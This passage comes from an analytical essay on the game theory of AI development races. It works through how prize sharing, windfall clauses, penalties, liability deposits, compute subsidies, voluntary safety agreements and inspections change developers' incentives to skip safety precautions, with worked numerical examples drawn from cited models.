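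*Short race with s = 1.5, if the loser gets its share only when the winner avoids disaster (own arithmetic).*

Sharing the prize leaves the collective threshold at 0.33, because it only moves money between developers. With an equal split, all three thresholds coincide and the dilemma zone disappears. Giving the loser the first quarter of the prize lowers the compliance threshold by 0.11, and giving the second quarter lowers it by twice as much. If the loser gets less than half, skipping precautions remains the best reply to a rival that skips them, because tying for half of the prize is worth more than the loser's share.

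In a larger group, the losers' combined share of the prize must be larger. With five developers, the compliance threshold falls to 0.33 only when the four losers together get 80% of the prize (own arithmetic). Sharing the prize has no effect in a very long race, because developers then compete for market income.

Tan reaches a similar result for two countries that could each launch artificial general intelligence. The loser's share at which neither launches too early for their joint good is

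(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the chance that the system is safe, D is each country's loss from a disaster and I is the cost of launching. With the earlier values of 0.8, 400 and 10, the loser needs 47% of the prize. A share of 25% would double the prize at which countries launch, from 12.5 to 25, but launching is good for the pair only above 212.5 (own arithmetic). The required share also rises with D, so a clause that is generous enough for a moderate danger can be too weak for a severe one.

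### Windfall clauses

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. Like an income tax, the pledge would apply higher rates to higher profits, with profits measured relative to the world economy.

The money in this proposal goes to good causes rather than to the loser. If every winner donates the same percentage and no developer cares about the causes, the donation reduces the payoffs from cheating and complying by the same proportion, so the compliance threshold stays at 0.67. The rising rates lower the threshold a little, because a lone winner pays a higher rate than two developers that split the prize. If a developer gives away 20% when it wins half the prize and 40% when it wins the whole prize, the threshold falls to 0.56 (own arithmetic).

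The clause has a much larger effect if developers value what the money pays for. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add the clause to the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which each firm gives up some speed for safety and the best performer wins. They rate each outcome from 0 for a disaster to 1 for winning safely. In their main example, two firms know each other's capabilities, and each rates a safe victory by its rival at 0.5.

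Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's average payoff is 0.58. If both firms pledge the entire prize, neither cares who wins, so the winner takes full precautions and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Each firm's payoff is then the value it places on the donation, so both gain from pledging the entire prize if they value the donation above 0.58. If they value it at 0.75, pledging half of the prize lowers the risk to 14% and raises the average payoff to 0.65, while pledging all of it raises the payoff to 0.75 (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas).

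Bova and colleagues also find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, because they then expect less from racing. With five firms instead of two, each would gain from a full pledge even if it rated the donation at only 0.33 (own arithmetic), lower than it rates a rival's victory. They suggest that the clause bind no firm until every competitor has joined, so that no firm has a reason to wait for others to sign.

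Bova and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that a firm would stay in the clause after learning that it is ahead. Their evidence is that firms that know their positions would often accept some clause, but a firm that signed early has to keep the one it signed. A firm that is far enough ahead would have been careful anyway, so it gives away the prize without gaining any safety. With a full pledge and a donation worth 0.75, the leader would prefer no clause in about two thirds of races (own arithmetic). The clause therefore has to be legally binding before anyone knows who will lead. Even then, a company with windfall profits might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

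None of these models covers whether developers would invest less if they could keep less of the prize. Lower investment could make the race safer or deprive the public of useful systems.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty lowers the payoff from skipping precautions, whatever the rival does. The smallest useful penalty makes universal precautions an equilibrium, but only a larger one makes precautions the better choice for a developer that doesn't trust its rival to take them.

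| Disaster probability | All-safe is an equilibrium | Precautions are risk-dominant | Precautions are best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

*Smallest average penalty per round for a careless developer in the 100-round race (own arithmetic).*

These are averages, so the actual fine must be higher if some offenders escape it. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a careless developer survives 40% of the time, and a ruined one can't pay. For the fine to average 10 per round, it must take 25 per round from each survivor, a sixth of its winnings. If the regulator catches only half of the survivors, the fine must take a third of the winnings of those it catches.

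A reward of 10 per round for careful developers closes the same gap, but the sponsor must pay it to every developer that complies, whereas nobody pays a penalty that works. With two developers, the reward costs the sponsor 20 per round, a fifth of the prize's value.

Rewards and punishments can work in sequence. In their research agenda on the AI bidding war, Han and colleagues cite a policy called "first carrot, then stick", under which an institution rewards cooperation until it is common enough and then switches to punishing the remaining violators. In general models of cooperation, this works better than either reward or punishment alone, because the institution spends little on rewards while few comply and little on punishments once most do.

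### Penalties and rewards from rivals

Without a regulator, developers can reward or punish one another. They might report a careless rival to the authorities, or share knowledge and staff with a careful one. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* models these actions as changes in the developers' speed. A careful developer that punishes a careless rival slows the rival in the next round, but also slows itself.

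In this model, punishment can work even if it hurts the punisher as much as the offender. With s = 1.5 and no punishment, carefulness becomes risk-dominant at a disaster probability of 0.78. This threshold falls to 0.67 if punishment slows both developers by 0.75 steps per round, and to 0.56 if it slows both by 1.125 steps (calculated here from the study's payoffs). If it slows both by 1.5 steps or more, neither ever finishes and the threshold falls to 0.33, so the threat of punishment makes carefulness risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone.

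The weaker punishments work only because the model divides the prize by the number of rounds, which makes a late victory worth less. If the prize is worth the same whenever it is won, slowing a careless developer works only if it stops that developer or lets the careful one overtake it.

Punishment that slows a rival much more than it slows the punisher can make carelessness a losing strategy, even when disaster is so unlikely that both developers would earn more if both were careless. Suppose a careful developer gives up 0.3 steps per round to slow its careless rival by a whole step. The careful developer then moves at 0.7 steps per round and the careless one at 0.5, so the careful one wins the prize.

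Rewards don't have this drawback. In the model, a developer can give up some of its own speed to make a careful rival faster. This helps against carelessness only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 steps and the recipient gains 3, developers that give rewards are risk-dominant against careless ones at disaster probabilities above 0.44 (own arithmetic). But a developer does better by accepting rewards and giving none, so rewarders remain rare. They mostly convert careless developers into careful ones. Punishers displace rewarders when a population contains both.

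The study concludes that punishment reduces carelessness under a wider range of conditions than rewards do, but that rewards are safer when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. It recommends strong penalties where high risk is clear from the start, as with new aircraft and medical products.

### Liability for an unsafe launch

In Tan's launch game, the expected loss from disaster is the same for the country that launches and the one that follows, so it gives neither a reason to hold back. A liability that falls only on the launcher changes that. If the launcher owes an additional amount K when its system proves unsafe, and the loser gets no share of the prize, it launches once the prize exceeds

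(I + (1 − π)K)/π.

The liability K must equal 2D to delay the launch until it is good for the two countries combined. Normally a liability of D would be enough, because the launcher already suffers its own loss of D and the liability only has to cover its rival's. But a country that expects its rival to launch anyway ignores even its own loss, so the liability has to cover both. In the example with D at 400, a liability of 400 raises the prize at which a country launches from 12.5 to 112.5, and a liability of 800 raises it to 212.5. If a disaster also harms outsiders by H, the liability must be 2D + H (own arithmetic).

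Nobody can collect such a debt after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it for launching without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. He concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits still help and that the full rule could apply to severe disasters that people survive.

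The deposit he describes could be much smaller than his formula suggests. Under the formula, the launcher pays only if its system is unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example, whereas an uncertified launcher would lose its deposit every time. A guaranteed loss of 160 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 800 (own arithmetic). A smaller deposit makes the proposal more practical for moderate disasters, but the proposal then depends on strict certification, because a lenient certifier would let developers skip precautions without losing the deposit.

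Liability also does not reduce the prize for winning. A country that thinks losing would end its independence may be willing to forfeit any deposit it can afford, so Tan recommends combining liability with prize sharing.

 

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) responds to Tan by proposing a voluntary scheme that uses the race's own surplus to speed up safety research. Safer systems reduce the harm from an early launch, but they don't remove the incentive to launch early. If π rises from 0.8 to 0.95 in Tan's example, the prize at which launching becomes good for the pair falls from 212.5 to about 53, but without liability a country still launches once the prize reaches about 10.5 (own arithmetic).

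### Cheaper precautions and subsidised compute

Subsidising precautions raises a careful developer's payoff, but the benefit depends on the length of the race. In a very long race with b = 4 and s = 1.5, halving the precaution cost from 1 to 0.5 lowers the compliance threshold from 0.58 to 0.38. In the 100-round race, even free precautions lower it by less than 0.01. Faster precautions help more in the shorter race, but the threshold is still 0.55 when careless development is only 10% faster, because any lead wins the whole prize (own arithmetic).

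Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that if the hazard grows in proportion to a firm's distance above the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

A government could also subsidise computing power, which developers can use for safety or for performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between the two. In their model, the odds that a developer avoids disaster are proportional to

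(safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ),

and performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β. The exponents α and β measure how much additional compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and cheaper compute makes it safer if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles the compute it uses for both safety and capability. If θ is 2, its chance falls to about 86%, because the additional safety work doesn't fully offset the added difficulty of controlling a more capable system. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to about 91% (own arithmetic). A compute subsidy can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, and a government would need to know how the difficulty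 of safety grows with capability to predict which.

Subsidising only one developer can work if the subsidy is large enough. Rivals then have almost no chance of winning, and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A subsidy below that size can make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues add that even a huge subsidy might fail if developers value performance for its own sake.

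If the subsidy has to be moderate, the best recipient depends on θ. When θ is high, meaning that capable systems are much harder to make safe, supporting the more productive developer is better because a wider lead reduces the pressure on it to neglect safety. When θ is very high, no subsidy is better still. When θ is low and each developer can cause a disaster, supporting the less productive developer is better because a wider gap would push that developer to neglect safety.

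Subsidizing the most safety-conscious developer isn't reliably good either. It helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two developers' views of safety are closer, the subsidy can backfire by leading the rival to cut back on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but don't claim to have proved them. They suggest that future work consider offering developers compute discounts in return for a promised level of safety, which would stop them from spending the whole subsidy on speed.

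### Agreements that bind only those who sign

An agreement can change the consequences of refusing to cooperate. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that can agree before a race to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that refuses may skip precautions without penalty, but one that signs and then skips them is punished by its rival or an outside institution.

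The agreement works because signatories take precautions only when racing each other, so a developer that refuses to sign can't exploit a careful rival. At a disaster probability of 0.6, refusing earns it the none-safe payoff of 30 per round instead of the 60 it would earn as the only careless developer. Signing and complying earns 50, so it should sign. In general, signing is better than refusing whenever all-safe is better than none-safe. This is true when the disaster probability is above 0.33, compared with the usual compliance threshold of 0.67 (own arithmetic, ignoring the cost of the agreement and assuming that it deters cheating).

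In the simulations, most developers refuse to sign an agreement and skip precautions when the risk is low. At intermediate risks, they sign, comply and punish cheats. At high risks, they take precautions without an agreement. Cheats survive in some cases where punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows them, so an agreement needs sanctions that honest developers can use without losing too much speed.

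Han and colleagues argue that ordinary contracts could enforce such agreements, whereas a windfall clause would need substantial new legal institutions. Their argument is plausible for companies under one legal system, if antitrust law allows the contract, but it doesn't apply to rival states, which have no common court.

The model also covers only two developers at a time. If an agreement among five takes effect only when all five accept, one company that prefers that nobody take precautions can block it. If the agreement takes effect without that company, the signatories face a rival that takes no precautions, and the threat that made signing worthwhile is gone.

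### What verification has to detect

Enforcing any of these measures requires finding out whether a developer is skipping precautions, which may not show in its finished products. In their research agenda, Han and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require a minimum of transparency and allow international inspections to uncover secret projects, with separate penalties for secrecy and for a lack of due diligence. Tan lists monitoring of computing hardware and audits by independent organisations.

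The inspector also has to find a violation early enough for the sanction to change who wins. Suppose a careless developer moves 1.5 steps per round until an inspector catches it, after which a sanction slows it to 0.5. Its careful rival keeps moving at 1 and finishes a 100-step race first only if the inspector catches the offender within 50 rounds. If the careful developer imposes the sanction itself and this slows it to 0.7, it must do so within about 36 rounds (own arithmetic). Early detection matters less with a deposit, because the inspector can still confiscate it after the race.

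False accusations weaken a penalty because careful developers pay it too. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a fine must cost careless developers an average of 10 more per round than careful ones. If inspections catch 80% of careless developers and wrongly accuse 10% of careful ones, a fine of about 14 is enough. If inspections catch 50% and wrongly accuse 40%, the fine must be 100, and careful developers lose an average of 40 of the 50 they earn (own arithmetic). Developers would have good reason to reject an agreement with inspections that poor, even if they all wanted to comply.

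Even good inspections can provoke a hasty launch near the end of a race, so Tan recommends combining verification with prize sharing. A country about to lose has less reason to launch first if it will still get a share of the prize.

### The case against regulating low-risk races

At a disaster probability of 0.2, well below the short race's collective threshold of 0.33, careless developers average 60 each per round and careful ones 50. A rule that made both developers careful would therefore reduce their combined payoff by 20 per round. Han and colleagues add that heavy regulation can favour big companies over start-ups. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma: people can't predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. A regulator that has to act early may therefore punish risk-taking that would have benefited everyone.

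Voluntary agreements avoid this problem because developers sign only when they expect to gain. A penalty can avoid it too, if developers may pay it and carry on. In the short race, with an average penalty of 50 per round, a developer does best to take precautions if the disaster probability is above 0.33 and to skip them if it is below, whatever its rival does (own arithmetic). This penalty equals what a careful developer loses when its rival stops taking precautions. The regulator needs to know the size of the prize to set it, but not the probability of disaster.

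This works only if the developers judge the probability correctly and the regulator can collect the money even from those that are ruined. It is also expensive for developers in low-risk races. At a probability of 0.2, each would keep only 10 of its 60 after paying, unless the regulator returned the money in a way that didn't depend on their choices.

The stronger objection is that the 0.33 threshold includes only the developers' payoffs. A careful pair earns 100 per round and a careless pair earns 150 if there is no disaster, so if a disaster does harm H to everyone else, the threshold for society is 50/(150 + H).

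| Harm to outsiders, relative to a careless pair's earnings | Range in which none-safe is better for society |
|---|---|
| None | Below 0.33 |
| Equal | Below 0.17 |
| Ten times | Below 0.03 |

*Short race with s = 1.5, if precautions remove the danger entirely (own arithmetic).*

If outsiders also gained 50 per round from a faster race, the limit in the last row would rise to 0.06.

Voluntary agreements don't cover cases where only outsiders need protection. Suppose the disaster probability is 0.1 and a disaster harms outsiders by ten times the pair's earnings. The developers would refuse to sign, because each averages 67.5 per round when both are careless and 50 when both are careful. With outsiders included, however, none-safe is worth −15 per round and all-safe 100. To make all-safe an equilibrium wherever it is better for society, the average penalty would have to rise from 50 to about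 95 per round (own arithmetic), nearly the value of the whole prize to a careful pair.
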